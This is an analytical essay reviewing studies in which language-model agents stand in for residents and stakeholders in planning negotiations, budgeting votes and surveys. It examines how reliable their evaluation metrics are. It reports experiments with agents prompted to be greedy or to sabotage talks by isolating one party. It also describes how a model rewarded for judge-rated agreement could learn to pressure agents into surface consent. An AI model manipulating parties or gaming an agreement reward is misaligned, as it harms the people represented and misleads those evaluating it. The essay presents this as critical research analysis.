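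The algorithm comes closer to the negotiated rating in 31 of the 80 cases, the plain average comes closer in 42, and the other 7 are ties. The algorithm misses by about 0.41 points on average and the plain average by about 0.39. These differences are small, and tossing a coin for each of the 73 untied cases would give a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time. The table is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm is worse than averaging, and no evidence that it is better. Vivian Avenue, the worked example, is one of the 31 cases in which the algorithm comes closer.

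Even there it falls well short. For the consensus to reach 2.6, the most satisfied subgroup would need about 64 per cent of the weight, with the other five sharing the rest equally, but one round gives it 33 per cent.

Another street in the appendix, i06, shows how large the misses can be. The plain average of the subgroups' accessibility ratings was 2.483. The algorithm raised it to 2.706, but the residents negotiated a rating of 1.0, the lowest possible. Perhaps somebody pointed out a barrier that most of the raters had overlooked. A method that only reweights the original ratings would handle such a discovery badly, because a weighted average can't fall outside the range of those ratings, while a negotiated rating can.

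The accessibility ratings of street i04 raise the question of whether the negotiated rating is a good target. Disabled participants rated the street 1.0, but the negotiated rating was 4.0, the highest possible. The disabled participants may have learned something in the discussion that changed their minds, the others may have overruled them, or they may have given way to avoid a quarrel. The ratings are consistent with all three explanations. If the disabled participants were overruled or gave way, an algorithm that reproduced the 4.0 would be faithful to the real negotiation's outcome but would also reproduce its unfairness.

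This case is the best argument in the study for reporting the worst-off group's result next to any consensus. A planner who sees only the consensus rating of 4.0 will send the repair crew elsewhere, but the 1.0 from disabled participants on accessibility is a reason to follow up with them. Seeing that rating is useful even if the planner doesn't follow the maximin rule.

These results all come from 12 raters. Across six subgroups, that averages two people each unless some people belong to several, so one person's mood could change a subgroup's score a lot. Mushkani also acknowledges that image quality and the limits of what an image can represent restrict what a city can govern from pictures. The peer-reviewed articles that the thesis draws on cover the studies with residents but not negotiative alignment. A reweighted consensus is also still a single number, although Mushkani asks cities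 in the thesis to represent residents' values without collapsing them into a single target.

### The pilot with bargaining agents

The third version replaces the arithmetic with negotiation. Language models play the stakeholders and, with help from a neutral mediator, agree on a package within a budget. Mushkani and colleagues compare the negotiated package's scores with those of the base designs.

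| Measure | Before negotiation | After negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Total utility | 21.10 | 24.55 |
| Worst-group utility | 3.20 | 3.90 |
| Satisfaction at the 20th percentile | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.036 | 0.025 |

Every measure improved. Worst-group utility rose by 22 per cent and total utility by 16 per cent.

Together, the four figures fit six parties, because seven parties with at least 3.20 each would total more than 21.10, and five could not have a Gini coefficient as low as 0.036. If all the "before" figures describe one design and all the "after" figures one package, no party started above about 4.1 and none ended below 3.90. So no party lost more than about 0.2 points, while the average gain was nearly 0.6. By the pilot's own scoring, then, the agents improved the result without making any party much worse off.

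By the same arithmetic, there was little conflict to resolve. Before the talks, the six parties' utilities averaged 3.5 with a Gini coefficient of 0.036, which means that two parties typically differed by only 0.3 points. Afterwards they differed by 0.25. The residents' subgroups were further apart on Vivian Avenue alone, where their ratings have a coefficient of about 0.10. The comparison is rough, because utilities and street ratings use different scales and the coefficient depends on where a scale has its zero. Still, a design that already suits all six parties about equally is an easy starting point for a mediator. A harder test would begin with something like street i04, where one group gives the lowest score and the negotiated verdict is the highest.

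If 1.00 is the top of the satisfaction scale, at least about four-fifths of the scores had reached the maximum and could not show any further improvement. If the researchers used min-max normalisation, a 1 would be even less informative, because it would mark only the highest score observed.

### Who awards the points

The pilot's utilities come from a scoring rubric that lists what counts as good for each party and how many points it earns. Anyone can recompute a package's score and dispute a particular entry, which is an advantage over asking a language model how satisfied its character feels. But no resident judged the negotiated package, so the rise from 3.20 to 3.90 means only that the package contains more of what the rubric rewards for the worst-off party. If the rubric had the corresponding Montrealers' trade-offs right, the rise would also mean that they are better off, but residents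 were not asked about trade-offs in the rating and ranking tasks.

A rubric and an agent's instructions can also share the same mistake. Suppose a researcher believes that wheelchair users care mainly about ramps. If she writes this into both the agent's role and the rubric, the agent will demand ramps and the package with ramps will score well. The scores and the transcript will then seem to confirm her belief. Only somebody like Agnes, who wants a smooth surface and light, could show her the error.

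Mushkani describes a similar danger in city planning more generally. In the thesis's example, a borough with a limited budget commissions a model that scores streets for inclusivity. The scores become the reference point in meetings because they are easy to compare and paste into documents, "not because they resolve value conflict". They look neutral because the computer gives the same answer every time. A table of negotiated utilities to two decimal places would be just as easy to compare and paste.

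Montreal residents' judgements could replace part of the rubric. Street Review, the rating method in the thesis, trains a model on residents' evaluations and predicts how different groups would rate about 45,000 street-view images. Researchers could make pictures of each package and score them with such a model. However, a model trained on a few raters would have to extrapolate to the rest of their groups, and pictures can't show a bus timetable or the noise from a bar.

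Any replacement should also let people have no preference. In one of Mushkani's later workshops, residents compared images from two versions of an image generator, and 1,100 of their 2,100 judgements were neutral. An agent told to defend a position on every issue may invent conflicts or concessions on issues where the person it represents has no preference.

### The missing optimiser

Even if the rubric is right, bargaining may not have produced the improvement. A negotiated package can combine features from several base designs, and a combination may score higher simply because there are many more combinations than base designs. To find out what the agents contributed, researchers need a control without bargaining. The control would be an *optimiser*, a program that searches for the highest-scoring option, using the same rubric, features and budget.

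For a short list of features, this takes a few lines of code. The town with the cobbled street has five possible measures and therefore 32 combinations, 20 of which, including doing nothing, fit the budget of 600,000 euros. The town had considered only three of these, packages A, B and C. The other 17 include a package of ramps, benches and lighting. By the agents' points, it is worth 60 to the wheelchair user and 85 to the seniors, for a total of 145. Package B, the best of the original three, totals 140.

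Now suppose that the agents had talked for an hour and settled on ramps, benches and lighting. A researcher who compared this with the three base designs would report that negotiation raised total utility from 140 to 145. She would be correct about the figures, but a loop over 20 packages finds the same one in less than a second. (It also shows that B is still the best of all 20 for the worse-off party, with 65 points against 60.)

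An optimiser would not have helped Agnes, because it uses whatever points it is given, including the wrong ones. By her real priorities, the new package is worth 50, less than any of the original three, because it leaves out the smooth surface. The control can therefore show whether bargaining adds anything to a search, but checking whether the points reflect real people's priorities needs a separate test.

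If the agents reach the optimiser's package, the bargaining has found nothing that a search would not, though the transcript may still help someone who has to explain the choice. If they fall short, the difference shows how much is lost by bargaining, and researchers could run the talks again without the mediator to see whether the mediator reduces that loss. The agents can't beat a complete search of the same list by the same measure, but they might think of something that isn't on the list, such as moving a bus stop so that fewer people need to cross the cobbles. That would be a real contribution, and perhaps the most plausible reason for using language models here. The rubric would have no entry for moving the bus stop, though, so someone would have to decide how to score it.

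The pilot's abstract reports no comparison of this kind, but related research shows that one is practical. *Designing Equitable Transit Networks* (2022) uses direct optimisation to solve a budget problem for public transport in Chattanooga, Tennessee. For a range of budgets, it computes the network with the highest total utility and the network that is best for the worst-served travellers (the max-min rule). Below a certain budget, no network can benefit everyone, so the worst-served travellers get nothing. The max-min solution then has an average utility of zero, while maximising total utility still helps some people. A single package negotiated at a single budget can't reveal such a threshold. Running the Montreal rubric at several budgets would show whether the gain of 0.70 for the worst-off party depends on the agents' budget.

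*Consensus-based Participatory Budgeting for Legitimacy* (2023) is closer to the pilot because its agents reach agreement. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on projects for a share of public money. The study trains agents by trial and error to agree on a bundle of projects, using data from Polish localities such as Ursynow and Rembertow, and compares their bundles with those from two ordinary selection methods. The greedy method adds projects in order of rank until the money runs out, while equal shares gives every voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they support. The agents and equal shares chose projects with similar public benefits, with public space, education and culture featuring strongly in Rembertow. The greedy method's choices did not match the agents' in Rembertow or in Ruda, a third locality.

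These agents aren't language models and don't argue in prose, but comparing them with two baselines reveals more than a before-and-after table would. If the study had used only the greedy method as a baseline, the agents would have seemed to add a good deal. But the second baseline, a fixed rule for counting votes, selects similar kinds of project. Blair and Larson make the same sort of comparison for written statements, using a search that directly tries to raise the least satisfied participant's score without simulated bargaining.

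Researchers who use an optimiser must also define exactly what they are maximising, and people may disagree with the definition. *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?* (2021) tests this with human participants. The researchers computed the best bundle of projects from the same votes under five definitions of a voter's utility. For instance, one definition counted the funded projects that the voter had approved, and another added up those projects' costs. The researchers selected cases in which all five definitions produced different bundles. Participants played the owner of a management company and chose the bundle they considered most appropriate. They also ranked verbal descriptions of the five definitions, so that the researchers could see whether people choose the bundles that match the principles they endorse.

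The Montreal study could use this design with little extra work. Residents would see three unlabelled packages for a street they know: the best base design, the one the agents negotiated and the one the optimiser found. Wheelchair users, seniors and other groups would choose separately. If the rubric represents their values accurately, each group should prefer the package that scores highest for that group. If the groups prefer the negotiated package to the optimiser's, that package has something they value that the rubric leaves out.

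## Experiments run entirely among AI agents

In most stakeholder simulations, residents never see a package. Researchers write down the parties' values, language models or other programs bargain, and a formula or another language model scores the result. The Montreal pilot followed work with residents, but the values in the experiments below come from a classroom exercise, a census table or little more than the name of a neighbourhood.

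Using only AI agents lets a researcher rerun the same talks with one rule, prompt or mediator changed and see what difference it makes, which a town can't do with a real public meeting. But the results are about how agents behave, and real stakeholders may behave differently. If an agent prompted to act as an environmental group gives way in the tenth round, that shows how one language model responds to one prompt, whereas a real group might have walked out.

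### Bargaining with secret scores

Teachers of negotiation use *scorable games*, in which each player has a private sheet that gives points to each possible term of a deal. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts one such game for language models. A company wants to build something large, such as an airport, and a funder with a veto provides the budget. The other four parties include groups that would benefit but want better terms, environmentalists who want restrictions, and people whose work or living conditions the project threatens.

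The six parties bargain over five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals. Each party can earn up to 100 points from a deal and has a secret minimum score. A deal passes if at least five parties, including the company and the funder, get their minimum. Only 55 of the 720 deals pass, and 12 give all six parties their minimum.

The company opens with its ideal deal. The agents then take 24 turns in total. On each turn, an agent sees the last six messages, reasons in a private scratchpad, and publicly supports an earlier deal or proposes a new one. There is no mediator. After the last turn, the company names a final deal, and a program checks it against the score sheets. The other parties never vote on it, so an "agreement" is a deal they should accept based on their points.

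With GPT-4 in all six roles, 81 per cent of final deals passed, but only 33 per cent satisfied all six parties. In nearly half the games, a deal passed but left one party below its minimum. The rules prevent this from happening to the company or the funder, so it was always one of the other four. The success rate alone therefore does not show how the environmentalists fared.

The success rate also depended heavily on the reasoning steps in the agents' private instructions. With every step the researchers had devised, GPT-4 succeeded in 15 per cent of games. When they removed two steps, in which the agent added up its points for earlier deals and drafted three candidate deals of its own, the rate rose to 81 per cent. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that drafting candidates had led the agents towards deals that scored higher for themselves. The parties' values were the same in both versions,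 so someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the dispute was nearly hopeless.

The success rate also depends partly on how difficult the researchers made the task. When they changed the minimums so that only 17 deals passed, GPT-4's success rate fell to 30 per cent. All the models in the study are now several generations old, so the exact rates are out of date, but a newer model's rate would still have to be interpreted in light of the task's difficulty.

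The study included a small test in which each agent, before any talks, saw only its own instructions and guessed which option every other party preferred on each issue. GPT-4's guesses matched the score sheets 61 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5's 42 per cent. The people who wrote the game also wrote the score sheets, so the test measures how well a model predicts what a game designer thinks environmentalists want, rather than what environmentalists themselves want. For three further games, a language model wrote the parties and their preferences, and the researchers edited them and assigned the points, so no environmentalist was involved there either.

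### Greedy and hostile agents

Abdelnabi and colleagues then changed some agents' motives. The cooperative agents were told to prefer any deal above their minimum to no deal. A greedy agent was told to get as much as it could while still aiming for agreement. A saboteur did best if the talks failed, and was told to isolate one party by pushing for deals that party would oppose and others might support.

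| Agents with changed instructions | Final deal passes (%) | All six parties satisfied (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 33 |
| One greedy party that wants restrictions | 57 | 30 |
| Greedy company | 27 | 9 |
| Two greedy beneficiaries | 65 | 15 |
| Saboteur that picks its own victim | 63 | – |
| Saboteur with an assigned victim | 58 | – |

A greedy company did the most damage, which is unsurprising because the company writes the final deal. When a less powerful party was greedy, the final deal sometimes gave it more at the expense of the other agents or the company. The saboteur was more effective when it was assigned a victim, especially if its own preferences matched those of the company and the funder. The victim's score in the final deal fell. When the saboteur had no assigned victim, the other agents often sided with the majority against it.

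The saboteur rows use a stricter test than the first row. A deal in those games had to satisfy all five other parties, whereas a deal among cooperative agents could leave one of four parties unsatisfied. Some of the drop from 81 to 63 per cent may be due to this rule rather than sabotage.

These results can help anyone design a negotiation between AI agents, because they identify the right to make the final proposal as a weak point. They don't show how often real environmentalists or airport companies behave greedily, since the researchers specified the greedy behavior in the prompt.

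A group's result can also depend on which model represents it. When GPT-3.5 played the company and GPT-4 played everyone else, the success rate fell from 81 to 50 per cent, and every party was worse off. GPT-3.5 agents could also score lower than GPT-4 agents had in the same role. If a city let each group bring its own AI negotiator, the seniors' share of the budget might depend on how much they could spend on software.

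Most of these measures are calculated arithmetically, so they don't depend on a model's judgement. The exception is the check for leaked secrets, in which GPT-4 judged whether agents had revealed their scores in public. It found leaks in none of GPT-4's messages and in 25 per cent of GPT-3.5's. These results may well be accurate, but GPT-4 was both a player and the judge.

### Promises that nobody can take back

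In a scorable game, nothing is final until the last proposal. Real negotiators often settle issues one at a time, with different partners, and each settlement limits the next. Suppose the planner of the cobbled street promises the seniors their benches in the first week. That leaves 400,000 euros, so full paving with ramps is no longer affordable even before the wheelchair users have had a meeting.

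*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) sets up negotiation as a game. Each player has a list of actions it can promise, and it cannot withdraw a promise once made. On each turn, one player chooses a partner and makes an offer, which the partner accepts or rejects. When the turns run out, the program calculates how far the promises meet each goal and what each player gains or loses as a result. Some goals count in proportion to the promises made towards them, while others count only once every required promise has been made. There is no mediator, and all players can see each other's preferences.

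The players are planning and learning algorithms, not language models. GPT-5.2 read position papers by people who had played countries in a climate negotiation exercise, and extracted what each "country" most wanted to secure or avoid. The goals in the resulting games are therefore a language model's interpretation of what role-players thought a country would want. The benchmark presents the papers as role-play, not state policy, though its title includes the phrase "real negotiation data".

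Its main experiment compares ways of judging a half-finished deal. A short-sighted player considers only the value of the promises made so far. A cautious player assumes that good things will happen anyway, so it sees each new promise mainly as a risk. A third kind of player expects others to carry out credible threats, so it tries to secure gains early. The experiment measures how much the players' total payoff exceeds what they would get by acting alone.

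No approach was best in every type of game. In conflict-heavy games where most goals were harmful and some offers were traps, cautious players gained about 12 points in total, while players who expected threats lost 197. In games where most goals were beneficial, players who expected threats gained 54 and cautious players lost 261, although the 261 figure is very uncertain. In the five climate games, players who expected threats again did best, gaining 27, while cautious players lost 83. The groups that lost points did worse than if they had not negotiated at all.

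Testing stakeholder agents on a single dispute can therefore be misleading. An agent that looks skilled in one budget dispute may do badly in another simply because the second has more harmful outcomes to avoid. The measure is also a total, so a gain of 27 could include a heavy loss for one country.

### Simulated residents in two Beijing districts

Planning studies give the parties locations on a map. In *Large language model empowered participatory urban planning*, Zhou, Lin and Li (2024) simulated the redevelopment of two Beijing districts, with agents playing the residents: Huilongguan, a densely populated commuter suburb, and Dahongmen, an older, more haphazard district in the south. Each district has 42 vacant plots, and a planner agent assigns each plot one of eight uses, such as school, clinic, office or park. A later version of the study, *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban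 Planning* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail about the residents.

A version of GPT-4 that can read maps played the planner, and GPT-3.5 played 1,000 residents per district. The researchers drew the residents' ages, education and family sizes from census statistics and asked each resident agent to list the three to five types of facility it needed most.

The planner drafts a plan, and residents discuss the part near their homes. In the later version, 50 agents speak in each of three rounds while the rest receive a summary. The planner revises the plan for one community after another and has the final word, so residents can't block a plan they object to. In the earlier version, lower-ranking planner agents moderate these discussions, but they also revise the plans, so they are not neutral mediators. The plan must include minimum numbers of schools, hospitals and other facilities,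 but there is no budget, so residents compete for nearby plots without ever having to give up one facility to pay for another. Both papers acknowledge that they leave out land ownership and development costs.

A resident m's score is

Sₘ = (types on m's list available within 500 metres of m's home) / (types on m's list).

*Satisfaction* is the average of Sₘ over all residents:

Satisfaction = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / n.

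*Inclusion* uses the same formula but averages only over residents from groups that the researchers treat as marginalised. Unlike worst-group utility, this average can hide a large loss to one group. In the later version, 220 residents have special backgrounds: 10 elderly people living alone, 10 families with a sick member, and 50 each of parenting families, families with schoolchildren, "Beijing drifters" and office workers. Suppose the ten elderly people had every facility they asked for, and a new plan took all of those facilities away. Inclusion over these 220 would fall by less than 0.05, and an increase of 0.2 for each office worker would cancel the fall, even though the worst group's score had dropped to zero.

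The earlier version reports these results.

| Plan | Huilongguan: Satisfaction | Huilongguan: Inclusion | Dahongmen: Satisfaction | Dahongmen: Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.708 | 0.698 | 0.691 | 0.701 |
| Professional planners | 0.692 | 0.714 | 0.750 | 0.755 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.576 | 0.597 |
| Planner agent alone | 0.735 | 0.719 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| Planner agent after discussion | 0.784 | 0.764 | 0.784 | 0.794 |

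The plan from the discussion scores best in every column. Discussion reduced the share of residents living near a park or open space from 0.746 to 0.714 in Huilongguan and from 0.755 to 0.739 in Dahongmen, which suggests that the agents traded some greenery for other facilities.

But the first two rows give reason to doubt the score. In Huilongguan, assigning land uses at random satisfied the simulated residents slightly better than the professionals' plans did. It seems more likely that the score misses most of what the planners were trying to do than that experienced planners are worse than chance at placing clinics. Huilongguan covers only 3.74 square kilometres, so a circle of 500 metres' radius can cover about a fifth of it. With several plots of each type, most homes will be near most facilities wherever the plots are placed. The score also measures distance in a straight line, so a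 clinic at the top of a long flight of steps counts as available to Agnes.

A second weakness of the comparison with professionals is that the agents that discussed the plan had also written the lists used to score it. The researchers point out in the later version that the competing methods do not involve residents, and the reinforcement-learning program (which learns by trial and error) was optimized for different targets. So the table shows that a planner who hears people's wishes can satisfy more of them, which is an expected result but worth confirming for new software.

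The two versions also report different Inclusion scores for the professionals in Huilongguan, 0.714 in the earlier version and 0.475 in the later one, while the reinforcement-learning plan scores 0.716 in both. The agents' score barely changed, from 0.764 to 0.773, but their lead over the professionals grew from 0.05 to about 0.30. The size of that lead is unknown until someone explains the difference between the versions.

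An experiment in the later version gives more direct evidence of whose values the agents represent. The researchers removed every resident's profile and told each agent only that it was a resident of a region in the city, but still scored the plans against the original lists. Satisfaction and Inclusion fell by between 4.7 and 8.0 per cent. The profiles made some difference, but the plans kept more than nine-tenths of their scores even when the agents weren't told whether they were old, ill or raising children.

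Zhou and colleagues present the agents as a planning aid, not a replacement for residents, that "though not necessarily mirroring the real world" can reveal possible needs. In Huilongguan, one planner agent identified a community with no school and changed a commercial plot into one. An advantage of this use is that a human planner can check such a suggestion on the map, whether or not GPT-3.5 has accurate information about the residents.

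### A referendum of 77 neighbourhoods

Zhou and colleagues scored plans by the agents' own wish lists. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025) avoids this by taking its welfare measures from a conventional model of how people travel. Seventy-seven agents, one for each official community area of Chicago, vote on how to pay for the city's buses. They choose among 27 proposals, which combine three levels each of sales tax, bus fare and a fee per car trip.

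The travel model estimates how each proposal would affect congestion, bus service and the choice between bus and car, with the bus system required to cover its costs. It then calculates total utility, the utility of the worst-off traveller and the Gini coefficient. The agents see travel times and costs but not these three measures. They vote without discussion, bargaining or a mediator, and a voting rule picks the winner. In the main version, each agent ranks five proposals, and the count repeatedly eliminates the least popular proposal and transfers its votes until one has a majority.

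When GPT-4o played the communities, a proposal for a 1 per cent sales tax, a 75-cent fare and a 50-cent driver fee won all ten rounds. According to the travel model, this proposal is close to the best available combinations of total utility and equality. The proposal that is best for the worst-off traveller, which has the same fare but a 1.5 per cent tax and a one-dollar driver fee, got few votes.

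Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agents, voting for the same neighbourhoods with the same instructions, chose a tax of only 0.5 per cent in six rounds and agreed with GPT-4o's agents in four. Yan and colleagues then gave both models local data on incomes, household spending and use of public transport. With this data, Claude's agents chose the 0.5 per cent tax in all ten rounds, while GPT-4o's agents never did, which suggests that the disagreement did not come from ignorance of Chicago. A city official who commissioned this simulation would get a different tax rate depending on the model used.

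Representing Chicago's 77 communities separately also did not change the outcome of the vote. When GPT-4o voted as a single average resident of the city, the winners were the same, and in the same proportions, as when 77 agents voted with local data. Yan and colleagues respond that the 77 agents' votes were more varied, which is true and would matter to someone studying disagreement.

They find it reassuring that agents for poor communities tended to oppose higher taxes, while agents for communities with fewer cars tended to support driver fees. Both tendencies are plausible, but a model could produce them from common assumptions about poor people and drivers, and checking a simulation against a researcher's intuition is not the same as comparing it with voters. In the study's coefficients, the link between poverty and opposition to taxes in GPT-4o's votes also nearly disappears once the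 agents have local data, although the text describes it as becoming stronger.

The Houston results are less intuitive. About 4 per cent of travel there is by public transport, compared with some 30 per cent in Chicago. GPT-4o's Houston agents chose the lowest tax in every round, which Yan and colleagues suggest may reflect awareness of the local political culture. Yet the same agents chose the highest driver fee, one dollar per trip, in a city where nearly everybody drives, although they could have voted for proposals with no driver fee. A simulation can't establish whether Houstonians would vote this way after thinking carefully about congestion, and Yan and colleagues recommend checking the agents against surveys of actual communities.

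### Six moral viewpoints from one model

In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) has two panels of six AI agents debate how a group of English hospitals should allocate 32 ventilators among 58 patients who need one. OpenAI's o3 model plays every member. Each member gets its values from a written description of an ethical theory or a role, which Zohny based on philosophical, legal and professional literature. Both panels include a disability-rights advocate, an intensive-care nurse, a virtue ethicist and a consequentialist, who judges policies by their results. The first panel also has a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, who are replaced on the second by a legal adviser and a deontologist, who judges policies by duties.

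The panels chose among four fixed rules for allocating ventilators. The first gives ventilators to the patients most likely to survive and allows doctors to take one away if a patient gets worse. The second also ranks patients by likelihood of survival, but breaks ties for the last ventilator with a lottery that gives extra tickets to people from deprived areas and front-line health workers. The third forbids taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. The fourth resembles the first but favours essential workers. Each agent made an opening statement, replied to the others and cast a secret vote. The panels had no mediator and did not have to reach agreement.

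Both panels chose the second rule by four votes to two, but different members supported it. The nurse and the consequentialist moved from the first rule to the second, and the virtue ethicist moved from the second to the third. Zohny attributes these changes to the new members, who raised legal risk and the duty to a patient already on a ventilator. (The abstract counts four changed positions among the continuing members, but the votes show three.)

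The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because each panel met only once. Zohny ran o3 with a setting that allows its answers to vary, so the nurse might have voted differently if the first panel had met again with the same members. Running each panel 20 times would show how often votes change by chance, and would cost far less than convening one human ethics committee.

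The transcripts also show that an agent can follow its role in style but not in substance. In the first debate, the consequentialist calculated that reallocating ventilators would save lives and that the benefit outweighed the trauma to staff by about six to one. In the second debate, it gave more weight to public trust, lawsuits and staff leaving, and its new calculation favoured the second rule. Zohny notes that neither calculation has transparent inputs and calls the reasoning "adaptively convenient". The care ethicist supported its claims with inaccurate citations.

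A simpler problem is that the winning rule omits any mention of withdrawing a ventilator, which the other three rules address explicitly. Several agents still praised it because it would not take a ventilator from one patient to benefit another, and the nurse's agent called this a guarantee. That is a reasonable guess about what the rule means, and a human committee might have made it too, but the committee could also have asked the author before voting.

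Zohny acknowledges that the majority may partly reflect o3's tendency to favor options that seem fair and uncontroversial, because one model plays all six members. A panel of different models would help to test this. The vote matters little to Zohny's main purpose, which is to collect arguments in a form that people can inspect. The disability-rights agent produced a serious argument that a score counting existing impairments as signs of poor prognosis may push disabled patients down the list. Doctors can investigate that claim without believing that the agent represents disabled people's views.

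### Mediators tested on agents

None of the experiments so far has a neutral mediator. *SoCRATES* compares paired runs with and without a mediator. This is a better control than comparing the start of a negotiation with its end, because agents told to seek agreement may well reach it without a mediator.

But a single language model plays all the disputants, and a language model also judges how much they agree. A mediator could score well because it uses phrases that get this particular model to concede, or because the judge scores polite wording as agreement. Repeating the test with another model as the disputants and a third as the judge would help to rule out these explanations. Only trials with human disputants would show whether the mediator can help people.

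AgentMediation, Chen and colleagues' simulator of Chinese civil disputes, lets researchers vary the parties' strategies, the cause of the dispute and the mediator's expertise. The team reports patterns consistent with two ideas from sociology: *group polarisation*, in which discussion drives people towards more extreme positions, and *surface-level consensus*, in which people agree outwardly while the underlying conflict remains. These patterns do not establish that the simulation is realistic, because language models have learned from a great deal of writing about how people behave in groups and may reproduce a familiar pattern in a dispute where real people would not. Confirming the patterns would require records of real mediations, which are scarce because mediation is confidential.

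Surface-level consensus becomes a bigger problem when developers use simulated negotiations for training. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever a language-model judge decides that two agents have reached agreement. If the wheelchair user's agent says "I can live with that" and drops its demand for ramps, the model earns the reward. After thousands of such rewards, the model may have become very good at getting agents to say they agree. To find out whether it has learned to resolve value conflicts, the developer would have to check what each party gave up, using a measure the model was not trained on, and then test the model with people who are free to say no.

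## Comparisons of agents' answers with people's answers

An agent that starts with the wrong values will bargain for the wrong things, even if it behaves realistically. Survey researchers have the most direct evidence of agents' starting values, because they can ask a language model and thousands of people the same question and compare the answers.

A *silicon sample* is a set of answers that a language model gives when prompted with survey respondents' profiles, and that researchers use in place of the respondents' own answers. Argyle and colleagues popularized the idea in 2023 using GPT-3, a model now long out of date. They wrote a first-person backstory for each participant in a US election survey, giving details such as race, age, ideology and party, and the model then did tasks from the survey, such as predicting that person's vote (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025, *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das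 Man*). Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, credit the study with showing that GPT-3 could reproduce both single preferences and the way political attitudes go together.

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) reports a much larger and newer test. Pew built a "digital twin" for each of several thousand people who had answered one of three US surveys in early 2026, and asked the twins nearly 300 of the same questions. Pew's *Methodology* (2026) describes the steps. The researchers wrote a profile from what each person had already told them, including age, county, income, disability, religious attendance and past votes, and added 71 answers from an earlier survey of political attitudes. GPT-5.1, prompted to act as a social scientist, wrote observations about what the profile implied. Claude Opus 4.6 then took the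 survey as that person, one question at a time, with its earlier answers included in the prompt to help keep its answers consistent.

Most stakeholder agents get far less information than this. The Korean reactor agents each had five facts, about as many as a typical role prompt contains.

### Four ways to agree

Suppose 100 residents rate a plan to replace the cobbles from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly for). Forty answer 1, twenty answer 3 and forty answer 5, so the average is 3. If all 100 of their agents answer 3, the silicon sample has exactly the right average, but it shows general indifference when the residents are sharply divided.

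Comparing the distributions of answers reveals this. Researchers often use the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated shares for each answer. In this example, it is (40 + 80 + 40) / 2 = 80 percentage points, so 80 of the 100 agents would have to change their answers for the two distributions to match.

The agents' answers can also have the right distribution even when many agents answer differently from the people they represent. If the agents of the forty opponents answer 5 and the agents of the forty supporters answer 1, the shares match exactly, but only 20 agents agree with the person they represent. This might not matter to a pollster, but it would matter to Agnes, because her agent speaks for her in particular.

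A fourth test compares the correlations between answers, and a sample of agents can fail it after doing well on the other three. Suppose 100 residents answer yes or no to paving and to ramps. Thirty want both, thirty want neither, twenty want only paving and twenty want only ramps, so the correlation between the two answers is 0.2. Now suppose the model gives every agent the right answer on paving but then repeats that answer for ramps. Half the agents want paving and half want ramps, as in reality, and 80 per cent of their individual answers are correct. But the correlation is 1, and no agent represents the views of the 40 residents who want only one of the measures. A mediator would most like to hear from those residents, since they might agree to a trade.

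### Predicting experiments

Language models are good at predicting which of several messages or treatments will change people's answers most. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, published in *Nature* in July, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants from nationally representative US samples. In such an experiment, different groups read different texts, and the effect is the difference between the groups' average answers. According to taz's *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, GPT-4 received each study's design and profiles of fictional participants, with details such as age, education and party, and answered as those participants. The researchers averaged its answers for each version of the text and subtracted one average from the other.

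The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier working paper from the same project by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different collection of effects. The correlation stayed high for studies still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just reproducing results from its training data.

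GPT-4 also overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to taz, which reports that human forecasters do the same. The correlation can still be high, because doubling every prediction doesn't change it. On a second collection of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters.

Predicting the difference in support between two conditions is easier than predicting the level of support in either one. If the agents overstate support for ramps by 12 points both with and without a leaflet, the errors cancel and the predicted effect of the leaflet is still right. A town could reasonably use such predictions to choose which of five leaflets to try first. The error does not cancel for a bargaining agent, because it has to represent how much its party wants ramps.

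The experiments also measure effects on the public as a whole, whereas value conflicts arise because the same policy affects groups differently. Statisticians call such a difference an *interaction*, as opposed to a *main effect*, the overall difference a treatment makes. *The AI interviewer* cites work by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions. Not all of those interactions were between groups of people, so the figures are only tentative evidence, but they suggest that a model could predict the average response to new paving without identifying who is angry about it.

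### Matching individuals

Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people, gave each interview to a separate agent, and compared each agent's answers with those of the person it simulated. Shi and Haupt summarise the result as 85 per cent accuracy, comparable to people's own test-retest reliability. Because people don't always repeat their own answers, the score is the share of answers the agent matched divided by the share the person repeated. It is therefore higher than the share the agent matched. If Agnes repeated 80 per cent of her answers when asked again, and her agent matched 68 per cent of her original answers, the agent would score 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85.

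This is the best result for any method that aims to represent particular people, and it supports using interviews in stakeholder simulations. An interview-based agent can't replace consultation, because somebody has to interview Agnes first. But it could answer follow-up questions when she isn't available, as long as those questions resemble the ones researchers tested the agents on.

Raw match rates can mislead when one answer is much more common than the others. Revista Bula's *IA já consegue prever o que você vai curtir nas redes* describes a study in *Scientific Reports* that tested 27 models on 1,511 Serbian adults. The models predicted whether each person would like, dislike, comment on, share or ignore 56 social media posts, and on average 70.7 per cent of their predictions were right. Always predicting the most common reaction would have been right about 79.3 per cent of the time.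 In a second test, the researchers scored the best models on separating likes from dislikes, using measures that give no credit for guessing the common answer. These models scored about 65.5 per cent, where chance is 50, so they had learned something about individuals, but not much.

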